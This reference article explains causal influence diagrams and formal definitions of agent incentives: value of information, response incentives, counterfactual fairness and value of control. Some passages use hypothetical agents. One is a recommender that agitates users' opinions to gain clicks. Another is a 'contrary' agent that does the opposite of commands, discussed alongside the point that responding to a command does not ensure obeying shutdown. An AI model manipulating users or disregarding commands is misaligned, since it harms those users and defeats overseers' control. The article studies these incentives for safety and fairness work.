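# Causal Models of Agent Incentives: Formal Definitions for Intuitive Ideas in AI Alignment

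## Causal models of agents, and what a good definition must do

Causal models of agent incentives are mathematical descriptions of a decision-maker and its surroundings. Researchers in AI safety use them to give exact meanings to phrases such as "the system wants to control its users" or "the system responds to commands". The models combine influence diagrams with structural causal models. Influence diagrams come from decision analysis and show a choice, the information available when making it, and its payoff. Structural causal models come from statistics and computer science and are used to work out what would happen if part of a system changed. Since 2019, a group of researchers around Tom Everitt of DeepMind and Ryan Carey of the University of Oxford has used this combination to define incentives, intention, deception, harm and agency, often with tests that a reader can carry out on a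 diagram.

Causation is a natural place to look for such definitions. In an introduction to the work for a wider audience, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues point out that influence and response are causal notions, that intention concerns the causes of an action, and that manipulation and harm concern effects on someone's beliefs, actions or well-being.

Everyday words such as "wants" need more precise definitions when applied to AI systems. Imagine a recommender, a program that chooses which posts a user sees, that has learned to show political posts. The posts agitate users, and agitated users click more. One engineer says that the system wants to agitate people. Her colleague says that it wants clicks and that the agitation is a side effect. They agree on which posts the system shows, how users change and how many clicks follow, so looking further at the logs won't settle a dispute over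 the meaning of "wants". The first engineer might mean that the system would do better if it had direct control of users' moods. She might mean only that its posts change moods. Or she might mean that the posts earn clicks by changing moods, so the system would have no reason to choose them if moods didn't change. These claims are not equivalent. For example, a system that earned every click from catchy headlines, and upset people by accident, would change moods without gaining anything by it.

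*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), on which most of the later work builds, uses nearly the same case. The designers in its example want the system to show posts that suit each user's interests, but not to polarise users to make their clicks easier to predict. Stating this worry precisely requires a model in which "by way of the user's opinion" has a definite meaning.

### Variables, interventions and nested counterfactuals

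A structural causal model is a tuple $\langle \mathcal{E}, V, F, P \rangle$ that specifies a set of variables and how to compute each one. The set $V$ contains the endogenous variables, which are the ones the modeller wants to study. Each has its own noise term in $\mathcal{E}$, which represents everything the model leaves out, and its own function in $F$, which computes the variable from its direct causes (its "parents") and its noise term. $P$ is a probability distribution over the noise terms, which are independent of one another. No variable may cause itself, directly or indirectly. The noise terms are the only source of randomness, so their values determine the values of all the other variables.

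We can model the recommender with three variables: the post $D$, the user's opinion $O$ and the number of clicks $U$. The structure comes from *Agent Incentives*, but the numbers are illustrative. For now, we assume the recommender chooses posts by a fixed rule.

- Post: $D = \text{political}$.
- Opinion: $O = \text{agitated}$ if $D = \text{political}$, and $O = \text{calm}$ if $D = \text{neutral}$.
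- Clicks: $U = \text{appeal}(D) + 2$ if $O = \text{agitated}$, and $U = \text{appeal}(D)$ if $O = \text{calm}$, where the neutral post has appeal 3 and the political post has appeal 2.

To keep the arithmetic short, the functions here don't depend on their noise terms. The model's graph has arrows from the post to the opinion, from the opinion to the clicks, and directly from the post to the clicks. The clicks function covers four combinations of post and opinion, two of which never occur unless something interferes with the system.

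| Post | Opinion | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| neutral | calm | 3 |
| neutral | agitated | 5 |
| political | calm | 2 |
| political | agitated | 4 |

An intervention sets a variable to a value and leaves the model's other functions unchanged. The notation $do(X=x)$ means replacing the function for $X$ with the constant $x$, and $W_x$ denotes the value that another variable $W$ then takes. For example, $do(D = \text{neutral})$ replaces the rule of showing political posts and keeps the other two functions. The opinion becomes calm, and the clicks fall from 4 to $U_{\text{neutral}} = 3 + 0 = 3$. A soft intervention instead replaces a function with another function, such as one where a political post agitates only every second user.

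Setting a variable is different from observing it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) explain in their survey *Causal Machine Learning* that an observation narrows attention to the cases in which a variable happened to have some value, whereas an intervention concerns the whole population after someone has acted. Carey (2024) gives the example of a sprinkler and a lawn in his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. The sprinkler is on half the time, and nine times in ten the grass matches it, healthy when the sprinkler is on and unhealthy when it is off. Someone who sees healthy grass should put the chance that the sprinkler is on at 0.9. Someone who lays healthy turf learns nothing about the sprinkler, so the chance stays at 0.5. The answers differ because the causal arrow runs from the sprinkler to the grass, which a table of joint frequencies doesn't show.

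Counterfactual questions are the level above observation and intervention in the hierarchy that Carey takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They concern how things would have gone in a case whose actual course is already known, and even the full set of intervention results is not enough to answer them. For example, imagine a town where nine lawns in ten thrive only with water and the tenth thrives only without it. In a second town, eight lawns in ten need water, one thrives regardless, and one is dead regardless. In both towns, nine lawns in ten are healthy if every sprinkler is on, and one in ten is healthy if they are all off, so trials that water some lawns and not others cannot distinguish the towns. But in the first town, none of the healthy, watered lawns would have been healthy dry, while in the second, one in nine would have been. The functions and noise terms of a structural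 causal model capture this difference, so Carey uses such models, rather than probabilities alone, wherever a definition of an incentive involves counterfactuals.

The kind of counterfactual that matters most for incentives is nested. It lets an intervention reach a variable through one chosen intermediate and through nothing else. Write $\varepsilon$ for a setting of all the noise terms. Then

$$U_{O_d}(\varepsilon) := U_o(\varepsilon), \quad \text{where } o = O_d(\varepsilon).$$

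$U_{O_d}$ is the number of clicks the user would make in the original situation if an intervention set their opinion to what it would have been after seeing post $d$. In the recommender example, the neutral post would leave the user calm. The political post, with its appeal of 2, is still on the screen, and the calm opinion adds 0, so $U_{O_{\text{neutral}}} = 2 + 0 = 2$.

The system gets 4 clicks as it runs, 3 if the post is swapped outright, and 2 if only the post's influence on the opinion is swapped. Switching from the political to the neutral post therefore loses 2 clicks through the change in opinion and gains 1 back because the neutral post is more appealing. The two engineers lacked a number for what the recommender gains through agitation, separate from what it gains in other ways, and the 2 lost clicks provide it.

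The simpler intervention $do(O = \text{calm})$ also gives 2 here, because every user is calm after a neutral post. The two quantities differ if one user in four is agitated whatever appears on the screen. Forcing calm on everyone still gives 2 clicks, but the nested counterfactual leaves that quarter agitated, since a neutral post would not have calmed them, and gives $2 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 2 = 2.5$ on average. The nested counterfactual changes opinions only in ways that the choice of post could.

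### Adding a decision-maker

So far the recommender's choice has simply been given in the model. An influence diagram represents it as something an agent selects to obtain a payoff. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of nodes: decision nodes, usually drawn as rectangles; utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, whose sum the agent tries to maximize; and chance nodes for everything else (the 2021 paper calls them structure nodes). Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. An arrow into a decision node is called an information link and marks information the agent has when it chooses.

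In the recommender's diagram, the post is the decision, the user's opinion is a chance node and the clicks are the utility. There are no information links, because this recommender observes nothing about the user before it picks a post. A more realistic recommender would observe something about the user's existing opinions, which would add a node and an arrow to the diagram. Everitt, Carey and colleagues explain in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* that such a diagram specifies the agent's decisions, its objectives, the causal relationships in its environment and the limits on its information.

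In a causal influence diagram, every arrow between variables in the environment represents a direct causal influence. An ordinary influence diagram shows what the decision causes, since different policies lead to different outcomes, but its other arrows may represent only statistical dependence. If they do, as Carey explains, we can't use the diagram to work out what would happen if someone intervened on a chance node.

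A structural causal influence model, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"), is a tuple $\langle \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{E}, F, P \rangle$ of a diagram, noise terms, functions for the non-decision nodes, and a distribution over the noise. The agent's policy $\pi$ is the missing function for the decision. It picks the decision based on what the agent observes and a noise term of its own, which allows the agent to randomise. Adding a policy turns the SCIM into an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions and nested counterfactuals work as before. An optimal policy maximises expected total utility.

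A recommender that shows the political post with probability $p$ gets $4p + 3(1-p) = 3 + p$ clicks on average. This is highest at $p = 1$, so the only optimal policy is to show the political post every time. Under this policy, we get the same model as in the last few pages, but the recommender now shows the political post because it gets more clicks, so we can ask about the reasons for its choice.

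*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) connects this step with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing by its mechanism (the physical stance) and explaining it by its goals and information (the intentional stance). A plain causal graph can represent the physical stance, and an influence diagram can represent the intentional stance. The mathematics doesn't require the intentional stance. The modeller chooses to include a decision node (the rectangle) and a utility node (the diamond), and whether a given system warrants them is a separate question.

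Incentive analysis also assumes that the agent is competent. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) say in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that it can predict, imperfectly, what an agent will do without any knowledge of how the agent works inside, provided that the agent is "smart enough" to do what serves its goals. A chess program has an incentive to capture the opposing queen whether it runs on hand-written rules or on a neural network. However, the definitions describe optimal policies, and a real trained system may follow a suboptimal one.

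Most of the definitions in the 2021 paper cover a single decision. That decision can be a classifier's one prediction or the choice of a whole policy for a sequential task. Extensions exist for several decisions and several agents. Game trees already handle many moves and players, but Carey says the group did not start from them because a variable can exist in one branch of a tree and be missing from another. The effect of intervening on that variable, or its response to an intervention elsewhere, may then be undefined. Game trees can also grow exponentially larger than the corresponding diagrams, as Everitt and colleagues note in their progress post, and they do not show which variables are independent of each other.

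### What the diagram alone can show

Designers of an AI system can often draw the diagram long before they know the functions, but the diagram alone doesn't always determine which decision is optimal. If agitation added 0.5 clicks instead of 2, the arrows would stay the same, but the political post would yield 2.5 clicks and the neutral post would still yield 3, so the optimal recommender would show the neutral post.

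What a drawing can do is rule things out. The main tool is d-separation, a test for whether one variable can carry information about another once some set $Z$ of variables is known. It checks every path between the two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and it depends on how arrows meet along the path. The running example of the 2019 preprint, a program that recommends how many calories a user should eat, supplies two of the three patterns:

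- Chain, $A \rightarrow B \rightarrow C$. Physical activity drives a step count, and the step count feeds an estimate of the distance walked. Once the step count is known, the distance estimate adds nothing about the activity. A chain is blocked when its middle node is in $Z$.
- Fork, $A \leftarrow B \rightarrow C$. Activity affects both the step count and the user's fitness, so the step count is a clue to fitness. It stops being one as soon as the activity itself is known. A fork, too, is blocked when its middle node is in $Z$.
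- Collider, $A \rightarrow B \leftarrow C$. A burglar and a small earthquake can each set off an alarm. They have nothing to do with each other until the alarm rings; after that, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. A collider is blocked unless its middle node, or something downstream of it, is in $Z$.

A path is blocked if any pattern along it is blocked. If $Z$ blocks every path between two variables, $Z$ d-separates them, and they are independent given $Z$ in every model with that graph. If some path stays open, they are dependent given $Z$ in at least one such model, and Carey adds that they are dependent in almost all of them.

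A test of this sort, which uses only the diagram, is called a graphical criterion. Carey gives a small example, $O \rightarrow D \rightarrow U$, in which an agent observes $O$, makes a decision $D$ and receives utility $U$. The only path from $O$ to $U$ runs through $D$, which blocks it. The agent can therefore ignore $O$ and do just as well, whatever the three variables represent.

A graphical criterion is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive for a diagram, no model with that diagram has the incentive. It is complete if it rules out the incentive whenever no model with that diagram has it. A criterion needs both properties, because it could be sound but useless by never ruling anything out, or complete but dangerous by ruling out everything, including real incentives. Proving completeness requires constructing, for each diagram the criterion does not clear, a set of functions under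 which the incentive occurs. Such a diagram is said to "admit" the incentive, which means only that some model with that diagram has it. The recommender's diagram admits an incentive to change opinions, but whether a particular recommender has one depends on numbers such as the 2 clicks for agitation.

The asymmetry is convenient for safety work, because the assurance people most want is that something cannot happen, whatever the functions turn out to be. But that assurance depends on the diagram being correct. The strong claims in a diagram are its missing arrows, and if an arrow is missing that should be there, even a sound criterion can wrongly clear a system.

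### Where the framework came from

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, which aims to help people choose well. In 1966, Ronald Howard defined the value of a piece of information for a decision, and his later work with James Matheson made the diagrams a standard tool. The definitions of structural causal models and interventions above follow Pearl's book *Causality*. In 2002, the statistician Philip Dawid proposed combining influence diagrams with Pearl's causal models in a "functional influence diagram", which the incentives papers adopted and renamed. In 2019, researchers began using the diagrams to predict what a machine-learning system would do after training on some objective, rather than to advise a decision-maker.

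This work began with two preprints in 2019. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues drew the leading proposals for safe advanced AI as diagrams, so that readers could compare their objectives and causal assumptions. The other preprint, which contains the calorie example, defined incentives to observe a variable and to intervene on it, and gave graphical criteria for both. Carey and colleagues added the SCIM and two further incentives in 2020, and the 2021 paper merged the two lines of work. Some names also changed, which can confuse readers of the older texts. "Observation incentive" became "value of information", "intervention incentive" became "value of control", and "control incentive" became "instrumental control incentive".

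Carey, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Everitt founded the Causal Incentives Working Group in late 2020, and soon afterwards the institute counted four papers from the group in major conferences and journals. By July 2023, when Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) gave a tutorial on the subject, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, the group's members came from DeepMind and six universities. Its website lists PyCID, a Python package that the group presented in 2021. A user enters a diagram and its functions, and PyCID computes optimal policies, d-separation and the effects of interventions, and checks which incentives are present. Others have adopted the notation. For example, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states its problem in causal influence diagrams.

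The group wants consistent definitions so that results about one safety problem carry over to others. In the progress post, Everitt and colleagues hope for "a precise and broadly applicable language" for reasoning about how design and training shape behaviour. A reply in the discussion under Hammond, Everitt and colleagues' *Causality: a brief introduction* more modestly describes causality as mostly "a descriptive language" for talking clearly about AI systems. It concedes that causality does not in general solve the problem of reference, which is the problem of what in the world a model's terms refer to.

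### Carnap's four requirements

A definition can be applied consistently and still be a bad one, as it would be if we defined "wants" as "has more than a million parameters". The philosopher Rudolf Carnap addressed this problem in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), where he used the word "explication" for replacing a vague concept with an exact one that can be used in its place. He held that an explication can only be better or worse, not true or false, because the old concept was too vague for anything exact to match it. He gave four requirements for judging explications. Applying them to causal definitions of incentives is this reference's own choice.

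The new concept should be similar to the old one, applying in most cases where people confidently used the old word. Carnap allowed exceptions, and thought zoologists were right to depart from common usage when they stopped counting whales as fish. Researchers in this field test similarity mostly with small invented cases in which nearly everyone agrees on what an agent intends or whom it deceives, checking whether the definition gives the same answer. A mismatch counts against the definition, and counts more when the judgment about the case was firm to begin with.

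Exactness means having explicit rules for using a concept, which tie it into a wider system of concepts. The causal definitions start with an advantage here, because any two people who correctly calculate whether the recommender's clicks depend on agitation in a given finite SCIM will get the same answer. They may still disagree about which SCIM describes the product, in which case their answers are exact but concern different models.

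For Carnap, a fruitful concept supports general statements, which are laws if the concept is empirical and theorems if it is logical. A proof that a graphical criterion is sound and complete gives a theorem of this kind. It seems fair to count practical usefulness as well, so that a definition of manipulation that suggests how to train a non-manipulative recommender is more fruitful than one that only relabels the concept.

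Carnap ranked simplicity last, and asked that a definition be only as simple as the other three criteria allow. Simplicity still matters in this literature because authors often repair a definition by adding a clause for each awkward case. Eventually the clauses only record their author's judgments about those cases, and the definition has to be extended again when a new one comes up.

The requirements can conflict, as the engineers' quarrel shows. The word "wants" covered several claims, so a definition close to ordinary usage would have to cover them all and would be just as unclear. The researchers instead split the word into several technical terms. This loses some similarity, because no one term means what the first engineer meant by "wants", but it gives each of her possible meanings a test that the recommender can pass or fail.

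## What an agent wants to know and what it responds to

When an engineer says that a program cares about some fact, she may mean that the program would do better if it knew the fact, or that its decisions change when the fact changes. Often both are true. Someone deciding whether to water a lawn benefits from a weather forecast, and also waters less when the forecast turns to rain. In an example from Carey and colleagues, only the first is true. A pilot whose altitude sensors are irreparably broken would still gain a lot from knowing the altitude, but the altitude can no longer affect what the pilot does.

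The group's 2019 definition of an "observation incentive" depended only on whether the agent would gain from knowing a variable, so the pilot had one for altitude even though the sensors were broken. The 2020 paper argued that this definition overstates the incentives that shape a policy, and added a separate concept for what the decision depends on.

### Information that would help

The decision analyst Ross Shachter calls an observation material if losing it would lower the best result the agent can get. Write $\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M})$ for the highest expected utility that any policy achieves in a model $\mathcal{M}$, and $\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}$ for the same model without the information link from $X$ to the decision $D$. Then $X$ is material if

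$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}) < \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}).$$

Value of information extends this to variables the agent doesn't observe. $X$ has value of information if it is material once we add an information link from $X$ to the decision. $X$ can't be something the decision influences, because the new link would then create a cycle.

Carey also measures the value of information as the difference between the highest expected utility with the information and the highest without it. Suppose a player earns 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed, and 0 otherwise. A player who sees the coin earns 1, and one who doesn't earns 0.5 on average, so seeing the coin is worth 0.5. This assumes that the player uses the best policy in each case. The model has no action that uncovers the coin, so the result doesn't imply that the player will try to look.

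Sometimes the diagram alone shows that an observation $X$ is useless. Let $\mathbf{U}^D$ be the utility nodes downstream of the decision, and let $Z$ contain the decision and every observation except $X$. If $Z$ d-separates $X$ from $\mathbf{U}^D$, researchers call $X$ nonrequisite. Otherwise $X$ is requisite. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues prove that a single-decision diagram admits value of information for $X$ exactly when $X$ is requisite after we add its link. (For several decisions, complete tests exist only for some diagrams.)

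Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain these ideas informally with the example of Mr Jones, who sees the weather forecast and notices whether his newspaper has arrived before deciding whether to run his sprinkler. The forecast depends on the weather, which also affects the grass, so an open path connects the forecast to his utility. No such path connects the newspaper's arrival to his utility, so he can ignore it.

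The set of known variables must exclude $X$ itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that Nielsen and Jensen's 1999 criterion, read literally, includes $X$ in that set. Every path from $X$ would then begin at a known node and count as blocked, so the criterion would classify even the forecast as useless.

The test is sound because, if $X$ is nonrequisite, the expected utility of each possible decision does not depend on $X$ once the other observations are given. The best decision for one value of $X$ is therefore best for all of them, and the agent can choose it without observing $X$.

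Completeness is harder to prove, because an observation can carry information about utility without helping the agent choose. For example, the agent might learn from it only that utility will be high whatever it does. The proof therefore needs models in which the observation changes what the agent should do. In the simplest version, the agent gains 1 for matching a hidden random sign (plus or minus) and loses 1 otherwise. The observation reveals the sign, so the agent can get 1 with it but only 0 on average without it.

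### Changes that the decision follows

To define the response incentive, we fix a policy and then intervene on the world. The policy responds to $X$ if there is some intervention $do(X=x)$ and some setting $\varepsilon$ of the noise terms such that

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon),$$

so the agent decides differently because of the intervention. $X$ has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to $X$.

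The intervention comes after the agent has chosen its policy, and the agent can't revise the policy to account for it. If a prankster replaces Mr Jones's forecast with a false one, Mr Jones waters according to the false forecast. He would have chosen another policy if he had known the forecasts were unreliable, but the definition concerns the policy he actually has.

For a response incentive to exist, $X$ must influence something the agent observes, and the agent must have a reason to use that observation. The graphical criterion covers both conditions by using the minimal reduction of the diagram, which is the diagram without the information links from nonrequisite observations. The diagram admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to $D$.

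Carey and colleagues illustrate the test with a lecturer who wants students to do well in an exam and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Attendance depends on illness among the students and on the number of graduate students in the class. The lecturer knows the number of graduate students but can't know in advance who will be ill. The lecturer has also read the reviews of a recent paper. Only the number of graduate students can have a response incentive, because illness can't affect the decision and the reviews have no bearing on the exam.

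The soundness proof starts from the fact that every single-decision model has an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations. Under that policy, a change in $X$ can affect the decision only along a directed path that ends in a requisite observation. If there is no such path, the decision stays the same however $X$ changes. There is then no response incentive on $X$, because a response incentive requires every optimal policy to respond to $X$.

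That requirement has an odd consequence when information is duplicated. Suppose Mr Jones receives two forecasts that always agree. One optimal policy depends only on the first forecast and another depends only on the second, so neither forecast has a response incentive. Neither is material, because he could lose either one without doing worse, although he would do worse if he lost both. Carey later restated both definitions for sets of variables, and under the new definitions the pair of forecasts is material and has a response incentive.

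### The grade predictor

*Agent Incentives* applies both concepts to a university that predicts applicants' grades in order to decide whom to admit. The university wants accurate predictions, but doesn't want to treat students differently by race or gender. In its hypothetical cohort, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the university grade:

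$$\text{race} \rightarrow \text{high school} \rightarrow \text{education} \rightarrow \text{grade} \rightarrow \text{accuracy} \leftarrow \text{predicted grade}$$

The predicted grade is the decision and accuracy is the utility. The predictor observes the high school and gender, so each has an information link to the predicted grade, and gender affects nothing else.

Gender is nonrequisite. Its only arrow goes to the predicted grade, and the only path to accuracy that isn't blocked there goes back through the high school, where it is blocked because the predictor already observes the high school. The high school is requisite because the path from it through education and grade to accuracy stays open. The minimal reduction therefore removes the link from gender and keeps the link from the high school.

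In the minimal reduction, a directed path runs from race through the high school to the predicted grade, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race. But race has no value of information. Even if we add a link from race to the predicted grade, the high school is already an input to the prediction and blocks every path through which race could provide new information about the grade.

If the university hides the high school from the predictor, race no longer has any directed path to the predicted grade, so it can no longer have a response incentive. But nothing blocks the path from race to the grade any more, so the predictor would now benefit from learning a student's race.

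| Variable | Value of information, school visible | Response incentive, school visible | Value of information, school hidden | Response incentive, school hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | no | yes | yes | no |
| Gender | no | no | no | no |
| High school | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Education | yes | no | yes | no |

Each "yes" means only that the diagram admits the incentive. An invented example of a model that has the incentives on race involves two racial groups of equal size and two schools. In the first group, four-fifths attend North School and the rest attend South. The proportions are reversed in the second group. Students from North average 70 at university, and students from South average 60. The predictor's utility is minus the squared error.

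If the predictor sees the school, it should predict 70 for North and 60 for South, whatever the student's race. Its predictions average 68 for the first group and 62 for the second, and some students would get a different prediction if their race were different, because they would have gone to the other school. If the university hides the school, the best prediction is 65 for everyone. This adds 25 to the average squared error, since every prediction is 5 points away from the average for the student's school. Giving the predictor each student's race would let it predict 68 or 62 and cut the added error to 16, so the value of information of race is 9.

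Hiding the school therefore removes the response incentive but makes the predictions less accurate. Value of information appears in its place, so if the university later adds an input that depends on race, such as a home address, the predictor can use it to improve accuracy, and race may influence the predictions again. Everitt and colleagues suggest checking value of information early to catch such problems.

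### When every optimal policy is unfair

The response incentive on race has a direct connection to counterfactual fairness, a standard that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. Take everyone who has the value $a$ of a sensitive attribute and the same observations $o$, and imagine that their attribute had been $a'$ instead, with all the consequences that this would have had. A policy $\pi$ is counterfactually fair if their decisions would still have had the same distribution:

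$$\Pr_\pi(D = d \mid a, o) = \Pr_\pi(D_{a'} = d \mid a, o).$$

This must hold for every decision $d$, every alternative value $a'$, and every combination of $a$ and $o$ that can occur. The predictor that takes high school as an input fails this standard with respect to race, because some students would have attended a different school if their race had been different.

Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. If there is no response incentive, some optimal policy never responds to the attribute. That policy makes the same decisions after any intervention on the attribute, so it is fair. Conversely, if some optimal policy is fair, the set of decisions it might make stays the same after an intervention, although its actual decision could change because it may randomise.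 A policy that always takes the first decision in that set, under a fixed ordering of all possible decisions, is still optimal and never responds to the attribute, so there is no response incentive.

Kusner and colleagues had already shown that a decision can be counterfactually unfair only with respect to its causal ancestors, meaning attributes with a directed path to it. This tests whether any policy could be unfair, including one that serves its objective badly. In the original grade predictor, race and gender are both ancestors of the predicted grade. A predictor could unfairly deduct five points from every woman, but it would lose accuracy. There is no response incentive on gender, because an optimal predictor need not use it. There is one on race in models like the one with two schools, where no predictor can be optimal without responding to race. A university that trains for accuracy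 in such a case should expect a predictor that is counterfactually unfair with respect to race, even though nobody asked for one.

However, the absence of a response incentive guarantees only that some optimal policy is fair. Suppose the university wants a pass-or-fail prediction, and students from one school pass exactly half the time. Gender has no response incentive, but an optimal predictor could still predict that the women from that school will pass and the men will fail, because this loses no accuracy.

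It's also debatable whether every influence of race or gender on a decision is unfair. Carey recounts the alleged sex bias in admissions at Berkeley, where women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Silvia Chiappa, a fairness researcher, has argued that a disparity that arises from applicants' free choice of department is not unfair as far as the college is concerned. Her argument applies poorly to the grade predictor, where race influences which school a student attends, which may have little to do with free choice. The theorem can't settle such cases because counterfactual fairness treats all causal paths to the decision alike.

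### Disparities that training adds

In the example with two schools, the gap of 6 points between the groups' predictions equals the gap between their actual grades. Training can also widen a gap, or create one where the labels (the outcomes that a system learns to predict) show none. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, measure this with what they call introduced total variation. For a label $Y$, a prediction $\hat{Y}$ and two groups $a_0$ and $a_1$, it is

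$$|\mathbb{E}(\hat{Y} \mid a_1) - \mathbb{E}(\hat{Y} \mid a_0)| - |\mathbb{E}(Y \mid a_1) - \mathbb{E}(Y \mid a_0)|,$$

the gap between the groups in the predictions minus the gap in the labels.

In their first example, a model predicts whether job applicants will pass a hiring test, using only their degree. Among the men, 80% studied maths and 20% statistics, and among the women the proportions are reversed. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so the pass rates of men and women differ by 1.2 percentage points. If developers train the model to minimise squared error, it predicts 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians, which leaves the gap at 1.2 points. If they use zero-one loss, which counts only whether a pass-or-fail prediction is right, the best model predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. It therefore predicts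 a pass for 80% of men and 20% of women, a gap of 60 points.

Gender has a response incentive in both versions, because it affects the degree and the degree affects the prediction. Counterfactual fairness therefore rules out both predictors, although one reproduces a small existing difference and the other multiplies it by 50.

Ashurst and colleagues also show that a diagram allows every optimal predictor to widen the gap if and only if some requisite input is d-connected to the sensitive attribute, which is an easy condition to meet. For loss functions such as squared error, under which the best prediction is the expected value of the label, the predictor must also lack access to the attribute, and the attribute must pass the graphical test for value of information. In the hiring example, gender adds nothing once the predictor knows the degree, so squared error can't introduce a disparity.

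Their second example meets the stricter condition. A model predicts whether students will pass a final music test from the result of an earlier test. Women and men have equal aptitude and pass the final test equally often, so the labels are unbiased. But while all high-aptitude men pass the earlier test, only 90% of high-aptitude women do. A model given only this result can't distinguish a high-aptitude woman who failed from a low-aptitude student. The best predictor under squared error therefore scores women about 0.04 lower on average.

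Giving the predictor the students' gender as an input removes the average gap, because the predictor can then correct for the bias in the earlier test. Ashurst and colleagues prove that adding the sensitive attribute as an input always removes the incentive to widen the gap under this class of loss functions. The result counts against the common practice of hiding the attribute to make predictions fairer, but it protects groups, not individuals. Women who failed the earlier test see their score rise from 0.1 to 0.14, while women who passed it see theirs drop slightly, from 0.905 to 0.903. The guarantee also no longer holds if someone uses a cut-off to turn the scores into yes-or-no decisions.

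Letting the predictor use gender doesn't make it counterfactually fair. In the music example, gender already has a response incentive because it affects the prediction through the earlier test, and after the change it also affects the prediction directly. A designer should let the predictor use gender if the goal is to close the average gap, but not if the goal is counterfactual fairness.

A model can also move unfairness from one causal route to another. Suppose human reviewers give maths and statistics degrees the same score of 5, but unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. If 80% of mathematicians are men and 80% of statisticians are women, a model trained to predict these scores from the degree alone will score maths at 5.6 and statistics at 4.4. Gender had no effect on the reviewers' scores through the degree, but it has an effect of 0.72 on the model's scores through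 that route. The overall gap between men and women shrinks from 2 to 0.72, so someone who checked only the total would see an improvement, and an auditor who accepted the degree as a fair basis for scoring would also miss the problem.

Ashurst and colleagues tested how often training widens a gap by generating random six-variable models whose diagrams allow it, 1,000 for each criterion. The predictions widened the gap by more than 0.01 in 20% of the models under zero-one loss and in 16% under the better-behaved losses. Random models may not resemble real data, but the results suggest that a diagram can often allow this kind of unfairness when the system it describes has little or none.

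### An agent that does the opposite

Response incentives are usually unwanted in fairness research but often wanted in safety research, because an agent that ignores its instructions is hard to control. But a response incentive on a command doesn't mean that the agent will obey it.

An agent that obeys commands and one that does the opposite can have the same response incentive and value of information. In this example, each agent hears "go" or "stop" with equal probability, then goes or stops. The obedient agent gets a utility of 1 for doing what the command says and 0 otherwise, while the contrary agent gets 1 for doing the opposite and 0 otherwise. Both agents have the same diagram, with arrows from the command to the decision and from the command and decision to the utility. The contrary agent's only optimal policy is to go when told to stop and stop when told to go. Changing the command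 always changes its decision, so the command has a response incentive, as it does for the obedient agent. Each agent would get 0.5 on average without hearing the command and gets 1 with it, so the command's value of information is 0.5 for both.

The definition correctly implies that the contrary agent's decision depends on the command. It falls short only if "responds to commands" means "does as it's told", as it usually does in discussions of safe machines. Obeying a shutdown command, for example, requires a stronger condition.

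The definition also doesn't depend on how often an agent responds. The decision only has to change under one setting of the noise terms, so an agent that obeys "stop" on one day in a thousand and ignores it on the others still counts as responding to the command. Carey acknowledges that the graphical criteria don't measure the strength of an incentive, which depends on how strongly the variables affect one another. Everitt and colleagues concede in their informal account that a diagram shows only whether an agent has an incentive to respond at all, and they leave for future work the question of when it will respond appropriately.

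Knowing the functions as well as the diagram would solve part of this problem, because we could then calculate what an optimal agent does after each command and how often its decision changes. But to judge whether those decisions are appropriate, we must also specify what the agent should do after each command, and the definition of a response incentive does not specify this.

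## What an agent wants to control

The engineer who said that the recommender wants to agitate people could have meant that it would gain from setting their moods directly, that it can actually bring about such a gain, or that it agitates them as a side effect. The group's first definition of a control incentive, from 2019, covered only the first meaning. It had odd consequences, so the researchers added a definition for the second meaning and later one for the third.

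### Control that would help

In their 2019 preprint, Everitt and colleagues defined an "intervention incentive", which is the same as what decision analysts call positive value of control. An agent has one on a variable $X$ if it could reach higher expected utility by choosing the function for $X$ as well as its own policy:

$$\max_{\pi,\, g^X} \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,\mathcal{U}_{g^X}] > \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,\mathcal{U}].$$

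Here $\mathcal{U}$ is total utility and $g^X$ is a soft intervention that keeps the inputs of $X$ the same.

The recommender gets at most 4 clicks without control of the user's opinion. If it controlled the opinion, it could agitate the user and still show the more appealing neutral post, getting $3 + 2 = 5$ clicks. The value of control is therefore 1 click. The recommender would also stop showing the political post, since that post's only advantage was that it agitated the user.

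Control can also help by improving the agent's information. In the preprint's example, a program recommends how many calories to eat. It receives a step count from a fitness tracker and a walking distance estimated from that count. Control over the user's physical activity would improve fitness directly. Control over the tracker's firmware would make the step count more accurate, which would lead to better recommendations. But the program would gain nothing from control over the distance estimate, because it can already ignore the estimate and use the step count.

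In 1986, the decision analyst Ross Shachter gave a test that rules out value of control only for variables with no directed path to utility. The distance estimate has a path to fitness through the program's decision, so the test doesn't rule out value of control for it. The newer test, for diagrams with a single decision, does rule it out by using the minimal reduction, which is the diagram without its nonrequisite information links. The original diagram admits positive value of control for $X$ if and only if $X$ has a directed path to utility in the minimal reduction.

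To see why the test is sound, suppose there is no such path, and replace the function for $X$ with any other. The new model has the same diagram, so it has an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations. Under that policy, $X$ can't affect utility, so the agent could have used it without changing $X$ and got the same utility.

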